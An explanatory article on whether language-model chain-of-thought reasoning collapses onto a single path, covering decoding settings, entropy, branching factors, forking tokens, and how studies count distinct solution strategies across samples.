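# Does chain-of-thought reasoning in language models collapse onto a single path, and how is that measured?

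## What it means for reasoning to follow a single path

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method by placing a few worked solutions before the question. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. Developers now train models to reason this way without examples in the prompt.

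Most problems have more than one route to a solution, but a chain of thought is written as a single sequence of text. Several lines of research report that the other routes drop out as a model reasons, a loss often called "collapse". It can come from the procedure that picks each word, from training after pretraining, or from how the network works. It can also occur at different levels, and much of the confusion about collapse comes from treating evidence about one level as evidence about another.

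### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. It then uses a decoding rule to pick one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the rule picks a special end marker. A trace is the chain of thought produced by one complete run of the loop.

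Suppose a model is asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and assigns probabilities to three possible first tokens: "Factor" (0.6), "Using" (0.3), as in "Using the quadratic formula", and "Let" (0.1). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so every run starts with "Factor" and produces the same text. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three in ten runs start with "Using".

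Most systems sample from an altered distribution. A setting called the temperature, T, divides each score z before the conversion into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature T below 1 shifts probability towards the top-ranked token, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They cut the improbable tokens because sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text, since tens of thousands of such tokens together had a real chance of being picked. Searching for the most probable text instead gave endless repetition.

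These settings alone can narrow a model's output considerably. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran three open reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. In the example above, that temperature changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The top-p cut then removes the third opening, "Let", and leaves the other two at 0.76 and 0.24. Researchers who report how narrow a model is should therefore say whether they measured the distribution before or after applying these settings.

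All the traces that a model could write for one question form a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and the probability of a path is the product of the token probabilities along it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings, nearly all of them with negligible probability. Greedy decoding follows one path by taking the most probable token at each step, but the result may not be the most probable path. If the first token is "Factor" with probability 0.6 or "Using" with probability 0.3, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the greedy path starts with "Factor" and has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The path through "Using" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Sampling also follows one path, but picks each token at random according to its probability. With either method, the model can return to an alternative it passed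 over only by writing more text that leads there, such as "Wait, try the formula instead".

### Entropy and the two divergences

Three quantities recur in the research. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0.20 nats when the next token has two options with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and 1.39 nats when it has four equally likely options. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second. A trace's branching factor is the exponential of its average entropy per token.

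The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions. It is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the tokens in fact come from P:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and Q gives them 0.5 each, the KL divergence of P from Q is 0.49 nats and that of Q from P is 0.83 nats, so the order matters. The divergence of P from Q is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, which happens routinely with top-p truncation.

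The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

For the same P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.14 nats in either order. Its maximum is log 2, or 0.69 nats, when the two distributions share no tokens. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019) proves this from the fact that M, the average of P and Q, is never less than half of P, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report this maximum as 1.

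None of these quantities accounts for meaning. If one distribution puts all its probability on "So" and another puts all of it on "Thus", their Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, even though the reasoning may continue identically after either word.

### Four claims that share one word

Collapse at the next token means that the model has few plausible tokens to choose from at each step, and there is good evidence that this happens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens of reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, sampled at temperature 1. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means the top-ranked token had a probability above 0.998. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts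 of formulas. The high-entropy tokens were often words that redirect or begin an argument, such as "however", "wait" and "suppose".

Even so, a trace can vary when the top-ranked token dominates every step. If that token has probability 0.95 at each of 200 steps, a sampled trace equals the greedy one with probability 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average, the sampled trace departs from the top-ranked token ten times. Some departures only change the wording, such as "Thus" in place of "So", while others change the solution, such as "Using" in place of "Factor".

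Collapse within a trace means that the trace settles on one line of reasoning early and stays with it. In *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this the "prefix trap", in which a model that has committed to an early path struggles to correct course. As evidence, they point to the gap between a model's success with one attempt and its success with the best of many. The gap is weak evidence because it can also appear without early commitment. A model that always chose the right method but made an arithmetic error in the last line half the time would succeed in 50% of single attempts and at least once in 99.9% of sets of ten.

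Reasoning collapses across samples when repeated samples use the same strategy, meaning the key idea of the solution, even if their wording or order of calculation differs. For example, forty traces can differ in almost every sentence but all still solve an equation by factoring.

Collapse of the internal state means that the network cannot carry two continuations at once within a single pass, which is one run from the text so far to the next-token distribution. A spread-out distribution does not rule this out. If "Factor" has a probability of 0.6 and "Using" has 0.3, either could come next, but the decoding rule feeds only one back to the network. To test for collapse, researchers have to give the network an input that ordinary decoding never produces, such as a soft token, which is a weighted average of the vectors that represent several tokens.

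None of the four claims entails any other, because for each claim we can imagine a model for which it is true and the other three are false.

| Where alternatives are lost | A possible model that keeps them everywhere else |
|---|---|
| Next token | The top-ranked token has probability 0.95 at every step. The rare departures fall on words such as "Using" and "Wait", so traces change course midway and samples differ in strategy. Inside a pass, the network keeps both factoring and the formula in play. |
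| Within a trace | The opening sentence fixes the method for good. Half the samples open with factoring and half with the formula, the wording afterwards varies freely, and the network can hold both methods in one pass. |
| Across samples | Every trace ends by factoring, but only after it has tried the formula and dropped it. The wording varies freely, and the network can hold both methods in one pass. |
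| Internal state | Each pass carries one method forward. Many tokens are open, different draws start different methods, and a trace that has gone wrong returns in writing to an earlier step. |

If the top-ranked token had probability 1 at every step, all samples would be the same text and would therefore share a strategy. In the Qwen3-8B figures, the top-ranked token's probability is far below 1 at a fifth of the tokens.

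Some papers use similar terms for something other than the loss of alternative reasoning paths. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "reasoning collapse" for traces that become incoherent, drift off topic or loop. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "thinking collapse" for a drop in words such as "wait" and "maybe" after training by on-policy self-distillation.

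### How the question arose

The first chain-of-thought experiments used greedy decoding, which produces only one path per question. Two months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model was the same in both conditions, so greedy decoding had been missing useful paths. It is less clear how different those paths were, since voting also helps when all 40 traces use the same method and make unrelated mistakes.

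The phrase "greedy reasoners" comes from Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT small logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every vumpus is a numpus") and parsed each sentence of the output into a formal proof step. In puzzles that needed five deductions, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid. Its proofs failed mostly because, when several valid deductions were available, the model sometimes took one that did not lead to the goal. The longer it stayed off the correct proof, the less likely it was to return.

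"Greedy" here describes how the model chooses among valid steps, and changing the decoding rule did not fix the problem. When 40 samples were drawn at temperature 0.7 and the proof with the highest total probability was selected, accuracy on 100 puzzles was 0.56, against 0.545 for greedy decoding. In the failures that Saparov and He inspected, the model gave a wrong proof a higher probability than the correct one. In one printed example, the correct proof was among the samples but was not selected.

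This may not hold as well for later models. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find mathematics traces that took a wrong path, corrected it and reached the right answer. They found between 622 and 755 such traces for each of four models trained for long reasoning, but fewer than 50 for each of six standard models. Reasoning models write longer traces, so they have more chances to change course, but there would be no such cases if a trace could never leave the path it started on.

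Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Tree of Thoughts* that ordinary chains do not explore different continuations along the way, and they added an explicit search that does. They tested it on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several next equations and rated how promising each was, and the program kept the best five. This solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% for single chains and 9% for a majority vote over 100 chains.

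About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first three words of their first equation (such as "4 + 9"). At least one of 100 sampled chains was correct in 49% of the games, but correct chains were too rare for a vote to select them.

The debate extended from text to a model's internal computation when researchers began feeding models soft tokens, hoping that a mixture of several words would let a model pursue several paths in parallel. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared a model's response to a mixture with its response to each component alone, and hypothesized that "LLMs lack the ability to process multiple different semantic trajectories in parallel." On this view, the strongest component typically dominates what follows, even though the decoding rule has not discarded the others.

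## Measuring how many next tokens stay open

The easiest way to test for collapse is to examine the next-token distribution while a model writes. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but no judgement about what the text means. Researchers use the share of generated tokens that were top-ranked, the entropy at each step, and the branching factor, which averages entropy over a whole output.

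### The top-ranked share and entropy

The top-ranked share is the fraction of sampled tokens that were the model's most probable choice. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 95.1% and 97.5% of tokens were top-ranked in solutions to mathematics problems sampled from seven models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The sampling used each developer's recommended settings, including temperatures of 0.7 for Qwen3 and 0.6 for Llama 3. A temperature below 1 raises the top-ranked share, so these figures partly reflect the sampling settings. Averaging the top-ranked token's probability at temperature 1, before any truncation, gives a figure for the model itself.

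The top-ranked share does not determine the entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If the top-ranked token has probability 0.95 and there is only one alternative, the entropy is 0.20 nats. If a thousand alternatives share the remaining 0.05 equally, it is 0.54 nats, or 1.7 effective options. However, a low entropy H does guarantee a dominant token. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) states that the top-ranked token's probability is at least exp(−H), so at an entropy of 0.05 nats it must be at least 0.95.

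### From total entropy to the branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise a model's whole output with one number. They start from the total entropy of all outputs of N tokens that the model could write for a prompt. This total is the sum of the entropies at each step, averaged over the texts that could come before that step:

$$H(Y_{1:N}) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

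The exponential of the total entropy is the effective number of outputs, meaning the size of a set of equally likely outputs with the same uncertainty. The real tree of outputs is irregular, with many branches at some steps and one at others. Yang and colleagues replace it with a regular tree that has B branches at every step and therefore B^N endpoints. Setting the two sizes equal gives the branching factor:

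$$B^N = e^{H(Y_{1:N})} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N})}{N}\right)$$

A model that averages 0.2 nats of entropy per token over 100 tokens has a branching factor of only 1.22, but its total entropy is 20 nats, which corresponds to about 485 million effective outputs.

Nobody can list every possible output, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 per prompt. For short outputs, they compute the exact entropy at each step from the full set of tokens left after truncation. For long outputs this takes too much memory, so they use the average surprise of the tokens that the model actually picked:

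$$-\frac{1}{n}\log P(y_{1:n})$$

This works because the surprise of a sampled token, −log p, equals on average the entropy at that step. The deviations from this average at different steps are uncorrelated, so they tend to cancel as the text gets longer. Yang and colleagues recommend switching to this shortcut somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. They then average over the 50 outputs, take the exponential, and average the results over all prompts.

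With few samples, a single estimate based on surprise is usually too low, although the errors cancel over many repetitions. In the example with a thousand rare alternatives, the true entropy is 0.54 nats. Ten draws have a 60% chance of all being the top-ranked token, which gives an estimate of 0.05. Otherwise, at least one rare token appears and the estimate is about 1 or more.

Yang and colleagues observed this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose estimated entropy kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64. For a single output, the log-likelihood shortcut they present as a way around the problem is the same calculation as the naive estimate. Longer outputs help because they average over many steps. Yang and colleagues advise treating absolute branching factors as lower bounds and trusting the ratio between two similar models more.

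Truncation lowers the number further. Yang and colleagues measured the distribution after top-p truncation at 0.9, so a step counts as having exactly one option whenever its top-ranked token has a probability of at least 0.9.

### Base models and post-trained models

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues compared base models from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, which have only been through pretraining, with their post-trained versions (the paper calls them "aligned"). They sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, on tasks that included exam questions, news articles, stories, and continuations of random strings. Post-training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. It affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. Because post-trained models have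 so few options left, they also respond less to changes in decoding settings.

The gap is much smaller for reasoning at a lower temperature. Yang and colleagues had models solve multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU step by step at temperature 0.6. The branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3-70B base model, 1.28 for the post-trained version, and 1.23 for a Llama model of the same size trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The tenfold difference at the start of an output is therefore a poor guide to how much post-training narrows a chain of thought.

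In most cases the branching factor also fell as the output grew longer. It fell in base models too, and even when the prompt was a random string, so post-training cannot be the only cause. Yang and colleagues then replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. In three pairs of base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped at the point of substitution and then generally fell again as the model added its own text.

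This experiment isolates the effect of the preceding text, because the model and the position stay the same. It shows that the narrowing is reversible and does not depend on position alone. It does not show that a model's own text has a special effect, because the random tokens were both incoherent and not written by the model. Separating those two factors would require coherent text by another writer.

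Yang and colleagues tested more ordinary surprises by giving models a task, a plan and a message about what had happened next. In one scenario, a robot was carrying a package, and the message said either that it had reached a corridor as planned or that a cart was blocking the way. Messages that upset the plan also raised the branching factor compared with messages that confirmed it, although the difference was sometimes close to zero in the most heavily post-trained models.

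A "nudging" experiment tested whether a few words in the style of a post-trained model are enough to narrow a base model's choice of next tokens. The Llama-3-70B base model wrote most of each answer, but whenever its top-ranked token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these insertions came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU.

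Nudging isolates the effect of the inserted words because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues conclude that the narrow paths already exist in the base model and that post-training steers it onto them. But part of the drop may occur simply because the small model took over at the steps where the base model was least certain.

The post-training stage with the larger effect on the branching factor varies between models. In one series of models tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers) lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning then lowered it to 2.17. In the OLMo-2 family, supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in the 7B model, and preference tuning did in the 13B model.

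Yang and colleagues also tested models newer than Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024). They found that post-training lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2 too, though by less, and that Qwen3-4B-Instruct stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4. They left out Qwen3 models with a reasoning mode, but they compared Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary post-trained Llama models. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every matched length, so longer outputs alone don't explain the difference.

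Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports the same experiments and adds that majority votes were more accurate when the sampled continuations branched off early in a trace rather than late. Late branches share more text, so they also share more mistakes. The newest models in this work came out in 2025, so it is unclear how well the results apply to current models.

### What the average hides

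A model can have a branching factor close to 1 and still write many different traces. For example, if 95 tokens in a 100-token trace are certain and the other five are even choices between two options, the total entropy is 5 × log 2, or 3.47 nats. Dividing by 100 and taking the exponential gives a branching factor of 1.035, yet the model can write 2⁵ = 32 equally likely traces. All 32 use the same strategy if the five choices are between synonyms such as "So" and "Thus", but they may use 32 different strategies if the choices are between methods.

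Length changes the result as well:

| Length of trace | Even two-way forks | Branching factor | Equally likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 | 1.035 | 32 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 | 1.0035 | 32 |
| 1,000 tokens | 50 | 1.035 | about 10¹⁵ |

Adding 900 tokens of routine calculation lowers a model's branching factor without removing any alternatives. This complicates comparisons between reasoning models, whose outputs differ greatly in length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) proposes Canopy Entropy, which adds up the uncertainty along the whole output, including uncertainty about where it will end. Total entropy would be 3.47 nats in each of the first two rows.

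Tokenization also affects the branching factor for the same reason. If a tokenizer split the 100-token trace into 200 tokens with the same five forks, the branching factor would fall from 1.035 to 1.017. Raw values are therefore comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, so Yang and colleagues compare model families by the ratio between base and post-trained versions.

The average also doesn't show where in the output the choices occur. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each produce two tokens. One has two equally likely options at each step, and the other has four equally likely options for the first token but only one for the second. Both have a branching factor of 2 and four possible outputs, but in the latter model the first token determines the second.

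The branching factor also does not reliably predict how varied the samples look. Yang and colleagues compared it with a standard count of distinct word sequences in the sampled text, and the correlation was positive, negative or absent depending on the model and task.

### Forking tokens

In real traces, as in the 100-token example, most of the uncertainty comes from a minority of tokens. In Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B traces, a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats. Those tokens alone contribute at least 0.134 nats to the average, so the branching factor is at least 1.14. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same skew in two large collections of mathematical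 solutions, where only one token in 200 had an entropy above about 1.6 nats.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". In one of two tests of how much these tokens matter, they had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, using one temperature for the forking tokens and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. The model still performed well with a higher temperature at the forking tokens, but raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense.

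They then trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 45.6% after training on all tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods gave nearly the same results, and training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. Both experiments show that high-entropy tokens matter for accuracy, but they don't show that each one is a choice between strategies.

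Resampling gives more direct evidence that traces divide at these points. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) generated one solution to each problem in a mathematics benchmark. They cut each solution at five points where entropy had just risen sharply and at five where it had risen little or not at all, then sampled 16 new continuations from each cut. There were 0.63 distinct final answers per continuation after the sharp rises and 0.47 after the other cuts. The gap is modest partly because a continuation from any point can still divide at later forks. The description of the experiment does not mention matching the two sets of cuts for position, and an earlier cut leaves more room for continuations to differ.

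Many high-entropy tokens have little to do with strategy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected short phrases that recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and classed the tokens in them as planning tokens. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Their method selects recurring phrases, so it probably misses ideas specific to one problem. They also found that average token entropy can fall during training while the variety of planning phrases grows.

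Some of the other high-entropy tokens only reflect choices of wording. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) lists "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" among the most frequent low-probability tokens and describes them as largely interchangeable. An entropy cutoff can also miss words that signal a change of course. In 3.9 million tokens from Qwen3-1.7B, Peng and colleagues found that the 10% with the highest entropy contained 34% of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", while the top half contained 95%.

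To find the tokens at which solutions go wrong, Ko and colleagues ran 64 continuations from each token of a trace and estimated the chance of reaching the correct answer. They flagged tokens where the estimate fell by at least 0.18, with a higher threshold where it was noisier. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens that were not top-ranked made up 4.8% of all tokens but 52.8% of the flagged ones. When the researchers restarted this model's failed solutions on one set of school mathematics problems, new continuations succeeded 60% of the time from just before the first flagged token and 23% from just after it. So even when 95% of tokens are top-ranked, much of a solution's success can depend on the other 5%.

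Qwen3-8B picked 47.9% of the flagged tokens with near certainty, so these tokens can barely have changed its chance of success and are not evidence that entropy misses many decisive steps. If a token has a probability above 0.99, more than 99% of the continuations that start before it pass through it, so the true success rates before and after it differ by less than 0.01. A measured drop of 0.18 at such a token must be almost entirely sampling noise, which is likely to appear somewhere when researchers test every token of a long trace.

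However, a model can be certain and wrong. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. On text written by the trained versions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and 98% for the other. Inserting a small share of a trained version's tokens into the base model's text recovered the gain in accuracy.

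In the version that changed more, the base model had been confident at some of the altered positions. Entropy shows where a model's own samples can diverge, but not where a better-trained model would choose differently. In a similar token-replacement test, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) needed fewer replacements to recover the trained model's accuracy when it selected tokens by their change in log-probability rather than by entropy.

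Trying alternative tokens identifies forks more reliably than entropy alone. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) uses entropy only to pick candidate positions, then substitutes other tokens and generates continuations to see whether the outcome changes. This filters out cases such as "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the reasoning is the same either way. Testing every token this way takes a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces.

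## Counting the different solutions found across repeated samples

To test whether a model solves a problem in different ways, researchers sample many traces for that problem, label the strategy each one uses, and count the distinct strategies. The next-token distribution shows which words the model might write next, but not whether the resulting traces use different strategies. Sampling also works for models whose developers do not release token probabilities. The count depends on how finely the labels divide the solutions and on how many traces researchers sample.

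### Deciding what counts as a different strategy

Labellers need a more exact rule than "the same key idea". *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) counts solutions as different approaches only if they differ in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint (such as coordinates or pure geometry). Differences in wording, notation and layout do not count.

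People apply this definition fairly consistently. Lee and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions. The annotators agreed on 80% overall and on 91% in intermediate algebra, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Strategy counts in those two areas are therefore less certain, whoever assigns the labels.

Coarser labels give much lower counts. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 98% of the traces from seven models into three patterns: direct solution, reflection and verification, and exploration of multiple solutions. These patterns describe how a trace proceeds, not which mathematical idea it uses, so 32 traces could use five different ideas and all count as reflection and verification.

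Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared one human and one model solution to each of 4,895 hard problems, typically labelling each solution with three to five strategies from a library of 30 templates. The human solutions relied more on auxiliary constructions and symmetry, and the model solutions more on coordinates and algebra. The difference was largest in geometry. This suggests that models default to different methods than people do, but with only one model solution per problem, the comparison cannot show whether further samples would have used other methods.

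Researchers also have to decide whether to count incorrect traces. Lee and colleagues count only correct ones, which leaves out methods that a model tries but fails to carry out. *Poly-EPO* (2026) instead tells an AI judge to ignore the final answer, so the judge groups a trace containing a small arithmetic error with the correct traces that share its reasoning.

### Turning labels into a number

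The simplest summary is the number of distinct strategies, but it gives a strategy that appears once as much weight as one that appears in nearly every trace. The effective number of strategies takes the shares into account. Like the branching factor, it is the exponential of an entropy, here calculated from the share s of traces that use each strategy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j s_j \log s_j\Big)$$

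Suppose 32 samples split 28, 3 and 1 over three strategies. The shares are 0.875, 0.094 and 0.031, the entropy is 0.447 nats, and the effective number of strategies is 1.56. If the three strategies were equally common, the effective number would be 3.

The effective number is also less sensitive to labelling mistakes. If all 32 traces use the same strategy but the labeller mislabels one as different, the distinct count rises from 1 to 2, while the effective number rises only to 1.15.

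Both numbers can miss rare strategies. A strategy with a probability of 1% has a 72% chance (0.99³²) of not appearing in 32 samples, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if all 32 samples use the same strategy, the others could have a combined probability of up to about 9%, at a 95% confidence level.

Small samples also make the effective number too low on average. If a model uses two strategies equally often, the true value is 2. Estimates from four samples average 1.75, because the samples often split 3 to 1 or 4 to 0.

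This makes comparisons between models misleading when the samples differ in size. If researchers count only correct solutions, they have more traces from the more accurate model, and more traces reveal more strategies. Rarefaction corrects for this by repeatedly drawing the same number of traces from each model and averaging the strategy counts. In the 28-3-1 example, random sets of eight traces contain 1.84 strategies on average, compared with 3 in the full set.

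Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, used rarefaction to compare two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with different forms of reinforcement learning. They kept the 441 problems, out of 500 in a mathematics benchmark, that each version solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. They then drew eight correct solutions per version and problem, repeated this 10,000 times, and grouped the solutions into strategies by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes from a text).

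The version with standard training averaged 2.31 distinct strategies among eight solutions, or 1.97 effective ones. The version rewarded during training for spreading probability over correct solutions averaged 2.68 distinct strategies, or 2.24 effective ones. The most common strategy accounted for 68% of the solutions in the standard version and 61% in the other, so neither had collapsed onto one strategy. These figures cover only problems that both versions solved fairly often, and they depend on the automatic grouping of solutions. When the grouping put two solutions together, human annotators agreed 88% of the time.

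### Four frontier models on 80 competition problems

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared human strategies with those of four frontier models of early 2026. They chose 80 problems from three American school competitions, the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, and collected the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. They grouped these solutions by their decisive step into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem.

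One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from nine coloured cubes. One family of solutions uses the fact that each tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so only one count is needed. Another family splits the count into three cases by the colour of the unused cube. To check the grouping, two pairs of human coders independently labelled 30 of the problems and agreed on 93.3% of the labels.

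Each model received every problem twice, once with a request for a solution and once with a request for "multiple distinct strategies". Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then matched each output to a human strategy family or marked it as new, and judged whether the reasoning was valid. Across 924 outputs, they agreed on the family in 85.4% of cases and on validity in 93.9%. Human coders settled the disagreements.

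Human coders also reviewed a sample of the outputs on which the two AI coders had agreed. They chose the same family as the AI coders in 84.7% of cases, so about 15% of the agreed family labels are open to dispute. GPT-5.4 was also one of the four models tested.

| Model | Problems solved when asked for one solution | Valid strategies when asked for several | Human strategy families recovered, out of 217 |
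|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 (69%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 (46%) |

All four models solved nearly every problem but produced fewer strategies than the human collection contains. Asking for several strategies made little difference to accuracy except for Claude, whose accuracy fell to 86.2%. Together the models recovered 97% of the human strategy families in algebra but only 72% in geometry. They also produced 50 valid strategies missing from the human collection, 36 of them in combinatorics and probability.

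Yang and colleagues repeated the request for several strategies twice on 20 of the problems, which had 55 human strategy families in total. DeepSeek had recovered 28 of these families after the first run, 36 after the second and 38 after the third. Gemini had the highest total after three runs, with 39 of the 55 (71%). A single request therefore undercounts the strategies a model can produce, but the gains from repeating it shrink quickly.

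This design does not measure how much a model's solutions vary when the prompt doesn't ask for variety. When a model lists several methods in one response, the earlier methods are in its context and it has been told to use different ones. A model could list four methods on request and still use the same one in 32 independent samples. To test for collapse across samples, the researchers would have had to request a single solution many times per problem, but they did so only once.

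The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 217 human families come from many contributors. One person might well produce fewer strategies than one model. The four models together recovered 175 of the human families and added 50 new ones, for a total of 225. That makes them about as varied as the human collection, although they missed about a fifth of it. The problems and their solutions are also public, so the models may have seen some of these strategies in training.

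### Tasks with many correct answers

A list of strategies collected by people is never complete. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by using tasks for which a program can list every correct answer. One task is to find all course timetables without conflicts, and the other is to find all subsets of a set of integers that add up to a target. They measured recall, the share of all correct answers that a model found, and asked each model to rate its confidence in its response from 0 to 100.

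Models that wrote short chains of thought (Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) usually listed a few answers and then wrote that no others existed. For each of these models, confidence exceeded recall by an average of more than 78 percentage points. Models trained for long reasoning (Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini) found more answers and were less overconfident. Changing the temperature had little effect on recall, but adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a short-chain model's first response led it to find more correct answers.

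Guan and colleagues also pooled the answers from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which raised recall from 10% to 50% on the timetables and from 21% to 51% on the subsets. Different runs must therefore have found different answers, so the model had not collapsed across samples even though each run stopped early.

These tasks measure how many different answers are found, not how many strategies are used. A single systematic procedure could find every subset that adds up to the target, so low recall is evidence that the search in a trace ends too soon, not that the model is limited to one method.

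### What misleads text comparisons and AI judges

Labelling traces by hand is slow, so many researchers use automatic scores instead. Word-overlap scores measure how many words or short word sequences two solutions share, and embedding distance compares vectors computed from each solution. Lee and colleagues found that two features of mathematical writing distort both kinds of score.

First, most solutions to a problem repeat the same conditions, opening setup and answer format, which can hide a difference in method. Both scores were much worse at separating approaches on problems whose solutions shared more words.

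Rewording causes the opposite error. When Lee and colleagues slightly changed the wording or notation of solutions, pairs that used the same approach scored as more different than unaltered pairs that used different approaches. In one real example, two solutions that both used the discriminant of a quadratic scored as more different than two that used different methods but similar notation.

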